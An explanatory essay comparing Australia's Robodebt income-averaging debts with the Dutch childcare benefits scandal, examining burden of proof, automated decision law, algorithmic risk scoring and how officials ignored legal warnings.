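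After all objections and appeals, the CAF 11 parents still had to repay benefit in 539 of the 790 cases, a total of €2.9 million. The average repayment was €5,404 for a single year's benefit, and many families had debts for two or three years at once.

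## How citizens came to carry the burden of proof

In both countries, many people lost money because a document was missing. It might be a payslip from 2011 in Australia, or a receipt for the last few hundred euros of a year's childcare in the Netherlands. The burden of proof determines who loses in such cases, but the phrase can mean three things: the legal duty to prove a case, the practical work of gathering evidence, or the risk of losing if the evidence is never found.

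The burden of proof and the work of finding evidence can fall on different people. If a landlord sues a former tenant for unpaid rent, the landlord has to prove the debt, and loses if neither of them can find a record. But the tenant may do most of the searching, since an old bank statement is the quickest way to settle the dispute.

| | Australia before Robodebt | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
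|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to prove the case | The agency | Still the agency | The parent |
| Work of gathering evidence | The recipient, then officers with legal powers | The recipient | The parent, often without knowing what was missing |
| Risk of missing evidence | Mostly the agency, though officers could average as a last resort | The recipient | The parent, often for the whole year's benefit |

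### What Australian law required of the agency

Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the legal argument for Deanna Amato in her test case against Robodebt, used older court decisions to work out what the Social Security Act required of officials. In a 1982 case about child endowment, the head of the social security department argued that the law on overpayments was "self-operating", so no official had made a decision that a tribunal could review. All three judges disagreed and held that an official had to determine that the conditions for a debt existed before the department could recover it.

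Under Australian tax law, a notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of what a person owes unless the taxpayer proves otherwise in a particular kind of appeal. Parliament never gave Centrelink debt notices the same legal effect.

Officials also had the means to do their duty, because section 192 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 let them require an employer or a bank to hand over information that might show whether a payment had been due. Section 69 let them demand a statement from former recipients about something that might have affected a past payment, but only if it had happened in the previous 13 weeks. Victoria Legal Aid argued that Robodebt got around this limit by expecting people to account for earnings from years before.

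### How doing nothing came to create a debt

The plan to apply the tax data to anyone who did not respond grew out of a January 2014 paper on self-service in DHS's compliance branch. Under the discussion paper that followed on 28 March, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS would also warn recipients that the data might reduce their payment or leave them with a debt, tell them about their appeal rights and give them a number to call. An unanswered letter would now end the inquiry, whereas under the older check it had left the officer with more work to do.

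DHS's own lawyers noticed part of the problem in July 2014, when one of them, John Barnett, raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts. The legal division suggested that letters refer to a "possible debt" without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, the director developing the proposal, replied in August that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, later gave evidence that the discussions with the lawyers had ended in agreement that internal reviews and appeals dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. But reviews and appeals could only help people who knew they had a debt, suspected it was wrong and felt able to challenge it.

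DSS raised the same problem in November. David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that he could not see how anyone would defend these debts in a tribunal, particularly when DHS had the legal authority to get income information from employers. He also thought it misleading to suggest that people could challenge a debt only by supplying evidence.

Five days later, on 12 November, DSS branch manager Murray Kimber described the idea in an email to colleagues. DHS would bypass the detailed investigation, smooth the income, notify the customer of a potential debt and "place the onus on the individual customer" to accept or challenge it. Kimber expected the lawyers to advise against the idea and planned to drop it. But his email is good evidence that, months before the government approved the scheme, officials understood it would shift the onus onto recipients.

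DHS's draft proposal that December presented the change as deregulation because recipients and third parties would have to supply fewer documents. Employers did get less paperwork, but recipients could avoid theirs only by accepting whatever debt income averaging produced.

### Finding payslips years later

To replace the average with their real earnings, recipients needed payslips or bank statements from the time. The alleged overpayments were often up to seven years old, according to Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor quoted in The Canberra Times' *Robo-debt an unlawful exercise, former appeals tribunal member says*. In *Robo-Debt Illegality*, Carney (2018) wrote that many people could not find the records because some employers had gone out of business and others would not cooperate. Most of the debts, he wrote, involved half a dozen jobs or more, so one person might have to chase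 several former employers. Many recipients were frightened of having done something wrong, assumed that Centrelink must be right, and paid.

A bank statement could only partly replace a payslip, because it shows after-tax pay on the day the bank received it, whereas the benefit depended on gross pay in the fortnight the person earned it.

Recipients also had no strong reason to keep the papers. The Royal Commission, in extracts published by Self Employed Australia, criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier when nobody had warned them they would have to. Recipients could not rely on old debts expiring either, because in 2016 Parliament removed the six-year limit on government proceedings over such debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat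 benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

DHS was much better placed than welfare recipients to get the evidence. An employer could ignore a former kitchen hand's request for a 2011 payroll record but was legally required to answer a section 192 notice from the department.

### Carney's argument and the tribunal decisions

Carney had also decided Robodebt appeals as a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. His argument against the debts had four steps:

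1. No provision of the Act creates a debt just because two sets of records disagree, so Centrelink has to establish an overpayment.
2. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, just as dividing a year's rainfall by 26 cannot show how much rain fell in one.
3. Centrelink has to produce evidence of the overpayment. Carney based this on *McDonald*, a 1984 decision of the Full Federal Court. He added that a debt is a grave allegation, so under the High Court's 1938 decision in *Briginshaw*, vague or indirect evidence is not enough.
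4. If Centrelink does not produce sufficient evidence, there is no debt in law.

A recipient's silence makes no difference to any of these steps, since failing to disprove a debt does not create one.

Carney described *McDonald* in slightly different ways. *Bringing robo-debts before the law*, in LSJ, states that Centrelink bears the onus of proof and cannot shift it to the alleged debtor, while his Austaxpolicy article refers to a "practical onus". The second description is probably safer, because a tribunal reviewing a decision considers all the material afresh and does not run a contest between two parties. On either description, though, Centrelink loses if the tribunal is still not satisfied that there was an overpayment.

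The use of *Briginshaw* is easier to dispute. People can owe money because of an innocent mistake, so a finding of debt need not imply wrongdoing. Carney answered that a welfare debt carries a moral stigma. His argument doesn't depend on this point, though, because averaging irregular pay doesn't prove a debt even to the ordinary civil standard.

A Senate committee had reached a similar view in 2017. It accepted that recipients could help verify their income but insisted that the final responsibility "must lie with the department" (reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices, 2018). It recommended that Centrelink resume this responsibility. Carney, in *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, argued that Centrelink had never legally stopped having it.

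Carney made the first of five decisions against the method on 8 March 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He had ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. He set aside its decision because averaged PAYG data could not prove an overpayment.

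Other tribunal members mostly agreed. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reported that 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for using averaging as evidence, while about 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Some of the 431 held that the debts were unlawful, while others found only that the department had not shown its figures to be accurate. These numbers cover only people who appealed, and DHS kept averaging other people's income despite these decisions.

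### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Both sides agreed on the facts of Amato's case in the Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). Amato worked for a café company during the 2011–12 financial year and began full-time study in February 2012. She reported her fortnightly income, and Centrelink paid her $2,882.20 in Austudy for 4 April to 26 June.

In September 2017, DHS wrote to her about a discrepancy, but sent the letter to an address she had left in 2014. She no longer received benefits and had no duty to update her address. A second letter, sent by registered post, was returned to DHS. In February 2018, a compliance officer phoned her on two consecutive days and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, the officer spread her annual pay of $24,811 over 366 days, which gave $949.05 a fortnight, and raised a debt of $2,924.28 plus a penalty. The debt was $42 more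 than all the Austudy she had received for those months, because the officer had included a fortnight for which DHS had never paid her.

By this time the scheme again involved officers. Their manual allowed them to calculate a debt from averaged PAYG data, but not from the income a person had reported at the time unless somebody had verified it. Amato's reports covered the right fortnights and nobody had found a mistake in them, yet the officer replaced them with a figure from the whole year. The manual also treated failure to provide income information as a breach of the recipient's obligations, which justified the penalty.

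DHS took Amato's entire tax refund of $1,709.87 in September 2018. She first heard of the debt from her accountant the following January. When she phoned DHS, an officer checked the calculation and removed the extra fortnight but kept the average. With the penalty, the new total was $2,754.82, and she agreed to a repayment plan.

She sued on 6 June 2019. On 9 July DHS used section 192 to ask the café company and her bank for records, and both had answered by 23 July. The records showed that DHS had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $485.16 overall. Getting the seven-year-old evidence had taken two weeks, but DHS had not tried until it faced a court case. It would presumably have been harder if the café company had closed or lost its payroll records.

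The government argued in its defence that, because Amato had not responded, officers could infer that she "did not dispute" the tax data. Victoria Legal Aid replied that this was true only in the sense that she had not objected, and she had not known there was anything to object to. It said officers had no basis for inferring that she had accepted the figures, especially after a letter had been returned.

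The judge never had to rule on this. Centrelink announced in an internal email on 19 November 2019 that staff would stop basing debts on averages alone, Pro Bono Australia reported. On 25 November the government conceded that Amato's averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). It had already repaid her money and now agreed to pay $92 in interest. Two days later, Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent, including that the government pay her legal costs.

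The orders stated that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The decision-maker therefore could not have been satisfied that she owed the debt. Victoria Legal Aid had also argued that reversing the burden of proof was unlawful in itself, but it did not list this among the three points conceded. This made little practical difference, because a recipient has nothing to disprove if an average is not evidence of a debt.

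### The Netherlands: more proof, less chance to supply it

Dutch parents had a legal duty from the start to prove their childcare costs, which is a normal requirement for people claiming money back. The Benefits office caused the trouble by demanding so much proof and doing so little to help parents provide it.

For example, the office told the mother who had taken her papers to Eindhoven that she had not given enough proof of payment. This could mean a missing invoice, a bank transfer that did not match the bill, or a page staff had lost while scanning, and each would need a different response.

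Amnesty International reported that parents who tried to find out which information the office considered wrong, or which evidence was missing, "were often met with silence". Amnesty based its account of the harm to families on the parliamentary inquiry and press reports, and did not count how often parents got no answer. But its account is consistent with CAF 11, where caseworkers deliberately did not ask for missing papers.

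In December 2019, some parents who had asked for their files received copies with page after page blacked out. They could not use these copies to check whether the office had lost a document they had sent, or what a caseworker had held against them.

The office's long delays in deciding objections also made it harder for parents to prove their case. Parents normally needed a decision on their objection before a court would consider whether the benefit had been due. As they waited, replacement invoices became more difficult to get from childminders who had stopped working.

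The two countries also handled missing evidence differently. When a payslip was missing, DHS used an invented fortnightly income, which could produce a debt of almost any size. The Benefits office applied the all-or-nothing rule.

### How far a duty to report can go

Agencies have good reasons to make claimants report their own circumstances. Claimants know before any agency does when they have taken an extra shift or changed nurseries. Relying on their reports lets the agency pay them quickly, and it is fair to expect people who receive public money to answer questions about it. Checking everyone is also expensive, as DHS's backlog of unreviewed matches showed.

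In 2018 the department told the Ombudsman that averaging used the best available evidence, and only when a customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information. This defence is somewhat persuasive if the person received the letter, understood it and still had the records. But often the department lacked better evidence only because it had not asked the employer. In Amato's case, it already had better evidence on file in her fortnightly reports.

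The argument for relying on claimants also gets weaker with time. When people report their income for the past fortnight, they usually know more about it than the agency does. Six years later, their employer's payroll records are likely to be more reliable than their memory, and the agency has the legal power to obtain those records.

High costs can justify checking fewer people, but not assuming that the unchecked people owe money. Suppose an agency has 100 mismatches and enough staff to investigate ten. It does not know whether the other 90 people owe anything. It could investigate the largest discrepancies and write off the small ones, or ask all 100 people for an explanation and use its legal powers to obtain records when someone cannot find them. If it sends 90 debt notices instead, it still does not know who owes money, and people it may have paid correctly have to do the investigating.

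Dutch parents did have to prove their costs, so the Benefits office could reasonably refuse to pay for hours of care they could not document. But it should first have told them which documents were missing and given them time to find them.

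## Whether the computer, the official or the law made the decision

When a recipient did not answer an OCI letter, software issued the debt notice and no official read the file. In the Netherlands, a caseworker examined each selected application, but a computer had often chosen which applications the caseworker saw. Many accounts call both systems automated decision-making, which is accurate for the OCI at its most automated but much harder to defend for the Dutch model.

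### A computer's decision becomes the Secretary's

Long before Robodebt, Australian law treated a computer's decision as an official's. Section 6A of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* lets the Secretary, the public servant who heads the department, arrange to use computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision made by such a program "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

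Lawyers call this a deeming provision because it requires everyone to treat something as true whether or not it happened. Here, the computer's decision counts as the Secretary's, even though the Secretary may never have heard of the recipient. The provision partly protects recipients, who can appeal against the computer's decision as they could against an official's.

Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, traced section 6A to a 2001 bill on debt recovery. The bill's explanatory memorandum described a modest program that would automatically deduct money from the payments of someone who already had a debt. But the wording of section 6A covers every decision under social security law, including whether there is a debt at all. Jobberns and Guihot found no debate about the section in either house of Parliament, and they found similar powers in 35 pieces of federal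 legislation, most of which had passed with little or no discussion.

The Administrative Review Council, an official advisory body, recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. Parliament did not include that limit in section 6A. The Royal Commission later complained, in a passage IDM quotes, that such amendments had been "piecemeal" and set no standards for which decisions agencies should automate.

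Jobberns and Guihot nevertheless write that Robodebt did not involve one of these sections. That is hard to reconcile with the OCI, which sent out debt notices that no officer had considered. The explanation may be that section 6A applies only where the Secretary has arranged for a program's use, and perhaps nobody had formally done so. If so, the OCI debts had another defect, because nobody with legal authority had made them. Debts that an officer calculated, like Deanna Amato's, did not need section 6A.

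Even if section 6A did apply, it could not have made the debts valid. It would have treated the computer's decision as the Secretary's, but an annual income total would have been too little evidence even if the Secretary had personally reviewed the file. The Solicitor-General's advice of September 2019 was also about the evidence. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes the advice that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid.

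### What DHS asked its lawyers in January 2015

On 8 January 2015 Jason Ryman, the DHS director developing the proposal, emailed three questions to John Barnett in the department's legal division. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the first two were about whether DHS could send someone a legal notice that required them to do something online. In the third, headed "Automatic application of outcome", Ryman asked whether his branch could apply the tax data to a person's record, and automatically assess their past or current entitlement, if they never went online or failed to supply documents.

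This question assumed there was an outcome to apply. For someone who had sent no payslips, the outcome rested on an average, and Ryman did not ask whether an average could count as that person's income. Belinda Lewis, another DHS lawyer, replied on 14 January with advice that Barnett had reviewed. She dealt only with the three questions, so the advice did not consider whether income averaging was lawful.

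Eight days later Michelle Poel, a colleague of Ryman's, drafted the missing question for Lewis, asking whether she knew of any impediment to applying smoothed income to a customer's record. Ryman told Poel to hold off, writing that "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date".

DHS had asked whether a computer could legally make the decisions, but not whether the decisions themselves were legal. A lawyer could therefore have read section 6A and correctly told Ryman that a computer was allowed to make the decision, even though the figure in it was worthless as evidence.

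### How silence became a finding about someone's income

For example, the OCI software converts annual pay of $26,000 into $1,000 a fortnight. This figure is provisional at first because the recipient can still replace it. But if DHS sends its letter to an address the person left three years ago and the deadline passes without a reply, the software treats $1,000 as what the person earned in each fortnight.

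Nobody involved stated that the person earned $1,000 in, say, the first fortnight of March. The employer reported only a total, which the tax office copied. The officials who designed the process had never heard of the person, and the person did not know that their earnings for that fortnight were in question.

DHS treated a recipient's silence as agreement, although it was very weak evidence of agreement. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), lists several reasons why people might not respond: they had not received the letter, had not understood what they were supposed to do, or thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but DHS did not issue them under any of its statutory powers to demand information, so someone who ignored one had not disobeyed a legal notice.

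DHS also treated the same $1,000, already its proof of income and of a debt, as proof that the person had broken the law. Its internal legal advice seems to have relied on the assumption that, if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income, which would justify the ten per cent recovery fee. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption".

The officials who wrote the rule that a recipient's silence would lead to averaging had made a decision about the rule, but no one had considered the individual case. That is not always objectionable. Most people accept that a speed camera can lead to a fine no police officer has thought about, because the camera measures the driver's speed, which is what the law penalises. The OCI did not measure fortnightly earnings, on which entitlement legally depended.

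### When a risk score counts as a decision

The Dutch model produced a score between 0 and 1, which formally did no more than move an application into a caseworker's queue. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee of the Parliament of Australia, lists the ways a computer can take part in an official decision. It can make the decision or an interim one, recommend an outcome, guide an official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding. Selecting applications for a caseworker to review, as the Dutch model did, does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

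European data protection law might still treat such a score as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. It is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved.

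SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. OQ, a loan applicant who had been refused credit, wanted to know how the agency had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court's own summary is worded slightly differently, referring to customers giving the score "a determining role".

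According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site on constitutional law, the ruling depended on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could question the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not have to explain the calculation.

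Whether the Dutch facts would meet this test depends on the decision in question. The decision to cut a family's benefit probably would not. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected, well short of "almost all". More importantly, they could not draw on the model's score because they did not see it. They also handled applications selected by a simpler rule, based on the size of the benefit, in much the same way.

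The answer is different if the relevant decision is the one to send an application for a manual check. Officials decided how many files their caseworkers could handle and excluded certain applications, but the score largely determined which of the rest were checked. A court would still have to decide whether a check affected people as seriously as being refused a loan. It might well say no for a parent who kept receiving the old amount. A new applicant who waited months for a first payment, with a nursery bill due every month, would have a much stronger case.

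The Court's concern about missing explanations only partly applies to the Netherlands. A Dutch caseworker, like a German bank clerk, could not tell people what had produced the score. But the Benefits office both ran the model and decided the claims, so parents did not face two organisations that could each refer them to the other.

The GDPR also took effect only in May 2018, five years after the model's first run, although an older European directive had contained a similar rule. The SCHUFA ruling came four years after the last run. It is therefore reasonable to argue in hindsight that the Dutch score was a decision, and the argument is more convincing for delayed payments than for the repayment demands that ruined families. The OCI would have been a much easier case in Europe, because when people did not respond, no human was involved between the calculation and the debt.

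### From the caseworker to the system designer

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the wider change. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with a person directly and has some freedom to judge the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case, but through a computer that structures the questions and often the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes cases from beginning to end, and most of the remaining staff design the system, maintain it or answer questions and complaints about it. Their examples included Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

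Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survives this change but moves from caseworkers to the system's designers. Suppose a law exempts anyone with a "reasonable excuse". A caseworker can listen to an excuse and judge it, but a designer has to decide in advance which excuses the form will offer, what happens if someone ticks none of them, and whether a blank counts as a no. Those choices then apply to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis worried that designers could in effect make law without the controls that apply to lawmakers, and that unusual cases would get no proper hearing.

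Robodebt follows this sequence closely. Under the older check, an officer using the Multical debt calculator was a screen-level official who could decide whether to phone an employer or believe an explanation. For the OCI, a small group in the compliance branch made these choices once, for hundreds of thousands of people, and wrote them into business rules. For the recovery fee, for example, officers once had to judge whether a person had a reasonable excuse, and the OCI replaced that judgement with a single question.

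Bovens and Zouridis were too optimistic in one respect about cases like this. They thought computers had made the application of the law nearly perfect, and they worried mostly about how this would affect hard cases. The OCI applied its rules very consistently, but its central rule was not in the Social Security Act. The people with the new discretion were also mostly compliance managers, who are easy to overlook if one thinks of system designers as programmers.

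The Dutch case fits only partly. Staff who built the risk model took over part of the choice of whom to check. The benefits software is a clearer example, because it had no suspension function and staff could not pause a payment without a formal decision against the family. But caseworkers still examined the documents, and the all-or-nothing rule came from a reading of the statute, so they would have had to apply it even if they had worked on paper.

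### Experiments on officials and algorithmic advice

Keeping an official in the process helps only if the official is willing to disagree with the computer. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They looked for two kinds of error. Automation bias means relying too much on a computer's advice even when other information suggests it is wrong. Selective adherence means following the advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned.

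Participants made hypothetical personnel decisions about schoolteachers. They received a prediction of how each teacher would perform, along with other information that could cast doubt on it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to computers than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

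| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, for both sources of advice |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this stereotype effect when they repeated the design with civil servants.

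They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal was the reason. The third experiment took place shortly after the scandal had dominated the news, which may have made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact. The third experiment also had different participants from the second, so civil servants might have behaved the same way before the scandal.

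The null result on automation bias shows only that participants did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. They could still have trusted both too much. Participants also made a hypothetical decision about a teacher, which does not reproduce the pressures of an office where staff have targets, a backlog and a manager who has told them what to find.

In both scandals, those office conditions probably mattered more than any psychological tendency to trust computers too much. Dutch caseworkers never saw the score, so they could not have over-trusted it, although knowing that a file had been selected may have made them suspicious. In Australia, the officer who raised Amato's debt was following a manual, and an officer who did not trust the tax data could have reached the same result.

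### What automation added in Australia

The false debts started with the manual version of 2015, before the automated Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), which suggests that software was not their main cause. Comparing the three stages can separate the effect of the software from the effect of no longer searching for evidence.

| Stage | Files a year | Did staff seek payroll records from employers? | Who averaged the income? |
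|---|---|---|---|
| Older check | About 20,000 | Yes, if needed | An officer, as a last resort |
| Manual version, from July 2015 | 100,000 assigned | No | An officer, after 21 days of silence |
| OCI, 2016–17 | 783,000 planned | No | Software |

The manual version was planned to cover five times as many files as the older check, with no automatic decision, and the OCI was planned to cover nearly eight times as many again. DHS did not complete all those reviews, so the ratios are only a rough guide. The software mainly added volume, since the unlawful step was already in place when people did the averaging by hand and was still there when officers returned to the process after 2017.

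The OCI also counted some jobs twice, sometimes deleted details of income that people had already declared, and treated certain allowances wrongly. Officers would have caught some of these errors, but the OCI would still have averaged income even if it had been programmed perfectly.

The budget explains why DHS stopped looking for evidence better than the technology does. At a teleconference on 22 January 2015, Andrew Whitecross of DSS told Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for compliance, that officials would need more information before they could find an overpayment in a given fortnight. According to Whitecross's account to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute this. He replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information, and that the measure would not save $1.2 billion if it left out people with small discrepancies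 and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. Averaging was most likely to be wrong for the second group.

The next day Withnell told Malisa Golightly, a DHS deputy secretary, that DHS could also carry out the measure under its current arrangements if it was prepared to spend more. Golightly suggested keeping that option "up our sleeve" as a contingency. So senior officials believed they could pursue the debts without changing the rules, and they understood that doing so would save less. Automation mattered to this calculation because it made small discrepancies cheap enough to be worth reviewing.

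Suspicion of claimants explains how Robodebt won support better than it explains how the scheme worked. In a January 2015 interview, soon after becoming Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The budget package that contained Robodebt also included a fraud taskforce with seconded police officers. But when Jan Bailey proposed the automated calculation in a November 2014 email, she specified that the riskiest files would go through the existing kind of review. DHS would have an officer check the payslips of the people it suspected most and use averaged income for those it suspected least, the reverse of what a department acting mainly on suspicion would have done.

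Harsh law does not explain the false debts in Australia either. The Social Security Act was the same before and during the scheme, and it required officials to look at fortnightly income. The Department of Human Services had to ignore that requirement to raise the false debts.

### What automation added in the Netherlands

The order of importance is different in the Netherlands. In CAF 11, officials chose all 302 clients of a childminding agency without ranking them by risk score, ordered most of the payments to stop, and told caseworkers to look for defects. These families ended up with the same kinds of debt as families the model selected. As far as the official figures show, the model selected only a minority of the recognised victims. Without it, there would still have been a scandal, but it would have affected some different families.

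Caseworkers were more likely to reduce or cancel a claim when they already suspected a problem. In CAF 11, they initially reduced or cancelled about 97 per cent of the 2013 claims, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of the applications the model selected. The two groups are not equivalent, because inspectors had found real irregularities at the agency. But the difference is what one would expect if caseworkers who had been told that something was wrong searched harder and did not ask for missing papers.

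The Benefits office had to recoup €25 million a year from its extra checks, which gave it a reason to keep finding errors. This budget requirement does not explain why officials stopped payments to one agency's clients before reading their files, or why they feared that parents would forge any document they were asked for.

The law, or the way officials and judges read it, had the greatest effect on the size of the debts. Without the all-or-nothing rule, suspicion could still have led to many intrusive checks and a large number of modest bills. Under the rule, any of those checks could cost a family a year's benefit, whether it was prompted by an algorithm, a tip or the family's choice of childminder. The rule was not simply Parliament's decision, since the State Advocate had advised the office in 2009 that it could award a lower benefit instead. If the office had taken that advice, a family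 selected by the same model, with the same small gap in its papers, would have had a small debt.

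## Why warnings did not stop the Australian scheme

DSS officials concluded in November 2014 that income averaging did not fit social security law, but the government kept relying on it for another five years and twelve days. During that time, lawyers, front-line staff and tribunal members raised much the same objection. Catherine Holmes traced what happened to each warning. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* sets out her findings chapter by chapter.

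### The advice of late 2014

DHS described its idea to DSS at meetings in October 2014. Two of the DSS officials who attended, Catherine Halbert and Mark Jones, later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she had found the proposal laughable and he had wanted to swear. Neither said so to DHS, which probably came away thinking DSS liked the concept. DHS was guarded too. When a manager sent DSS some figures on the backlog that month, Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager, complained that "now we have given away control of it".

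Jones asked for policy and legal advice on 31 October, and David Mason's policy advice came a week later. He doubted that anyone could defend the debts in a tribunal and wrote that the calculation did not accord with the legislation. He also wrote that staff would have to investigate a debt fully if a customer asked for a review, in effect predicting that only people who complained would get the old check and that everyone else's debt would be based on averaged income.

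The legal advice did not arrive until 18 December and was one sentence long. It said that a debt calculated by smoothing income over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". DSS officials understood the advice despite its mild wording. Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, described it in evidence as "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported.

Nobody at DSS told DHS before Christmas about the legal objection to averaging. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December, and a week later he asked DHS for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. DHS therefore started writing a ministerial brief on averaging without having been told of the objection.

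DHS received the objection on 20 January 2015, when Halbert sent comments on the draft. One stated that DSS's lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with social security legislation. Withnell passed the comments to two of his managers with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". SBS reported that a DSS lawyer, Lisa Keeling, later found no evidence that her department had shared the advice with DHS before the scheme began. The comment and Keeling's finding can both be right, because DHS received the lawyers' conclusion without the document.

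DHS also had its own evidence. The Royal Commission found that in a 2014 DHS analysis, just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually. DHS therefore knew that the two methods seldom agreed, although the figure would include differences of only a few dollars and does not measure how large the errors were.

### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet proposal

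DHS needed funding approval for the scheme from the Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that decides the budget. In its early drafts, DHS was frank about the scheme. On 15 January 2015, it sent a brief to the office of Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, which said that the assessment would use "an income smoothing methodology" and might require a change in the law.

After DSS objected, Withnell rewrote the draft for Morrison. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Withnell removed every reference to smoothing, averaging, apportioning and the need for legislative change. DSS then put some of its legal concerns back in. The version Morrison signed on 20 February stated that the proposal needed new legislation, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason.

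The proposal that went to the committee on 25 March omitted even this warning. It stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and its checklist indicated that no legislation was required. A draft from the previous December had given the same answer and claimed that the legal risk had been assessed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that DHS had consulted any of its lawyers about that draft.

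The new wording suggested to DSS that DHS had given up averaging, since it said DHS was not changing how it assessed income. Holmes accepted that Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, did not know otherwise at the time, but concluded that Wilson had avoided asking too many questions because DHS was resisting DSS's advice and the minister wanted the measure.

The budget process was unlikely to expose the omission. The measure was one of 51 from the social services portfolio that year, and departments did not have to attach legal advice to their proposals. DSS normally kept its advice to itself to preserve legal privilege, the right to keep such advice confidential. Holmes doubted that this was a good reason, because the privilege belonged to the Commonwealth and departments could share advice without losing it. If DSS had attached the December advice, another department might have asked what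 had changed since then and learned that only the wording had.

### Complaints from staff, recipients and the press

The next warning came from the 2015 pilot, in which far fewer recipients responded than DHS had assumed when it estimated the savings. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS, but an email of 25 November recorded Withnell's advice that it was "not progressing to the Secretary". Holmes could not establish whether Campbell heard the results in conversation or never heard them.

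From early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and then her directors that the new process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt. On 25 January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. The same day, Campbell emailed staff to say that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts, almost the same assurance Cabinet had received two years earlier.

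By then newspapers were running many stories about false debts. DHS answered them with standard talking points, and the officials who approved these cared more about getting the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible" than about whether the points were accurate. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used individual recipients' information in the media to discourage others from speaking out. Holmes called this an abuse of power.

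When Cassandra Goldie, the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, wrote to Tudge, he fixed the practical problems she raised about how DHS was running the scheme, but did nothing about averaging or the reversed burden of proof. He treated cabinet's approval of the scheme, given before he became minister, as a reason not to reconsider averaging, and Holmes accepted that he felt bound by it. DHS had obtained that approval without mentioning averaging.

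By July 2017 Tudge also knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families had named the scheme as a factor. The deaths led, at most, to reviews of individual files. DHS's investigation of one death focused on whether staff had followed procedure. It missed that the man should have had a vulnerability flag, although he had told DHS in 2015 that he was suicidal.

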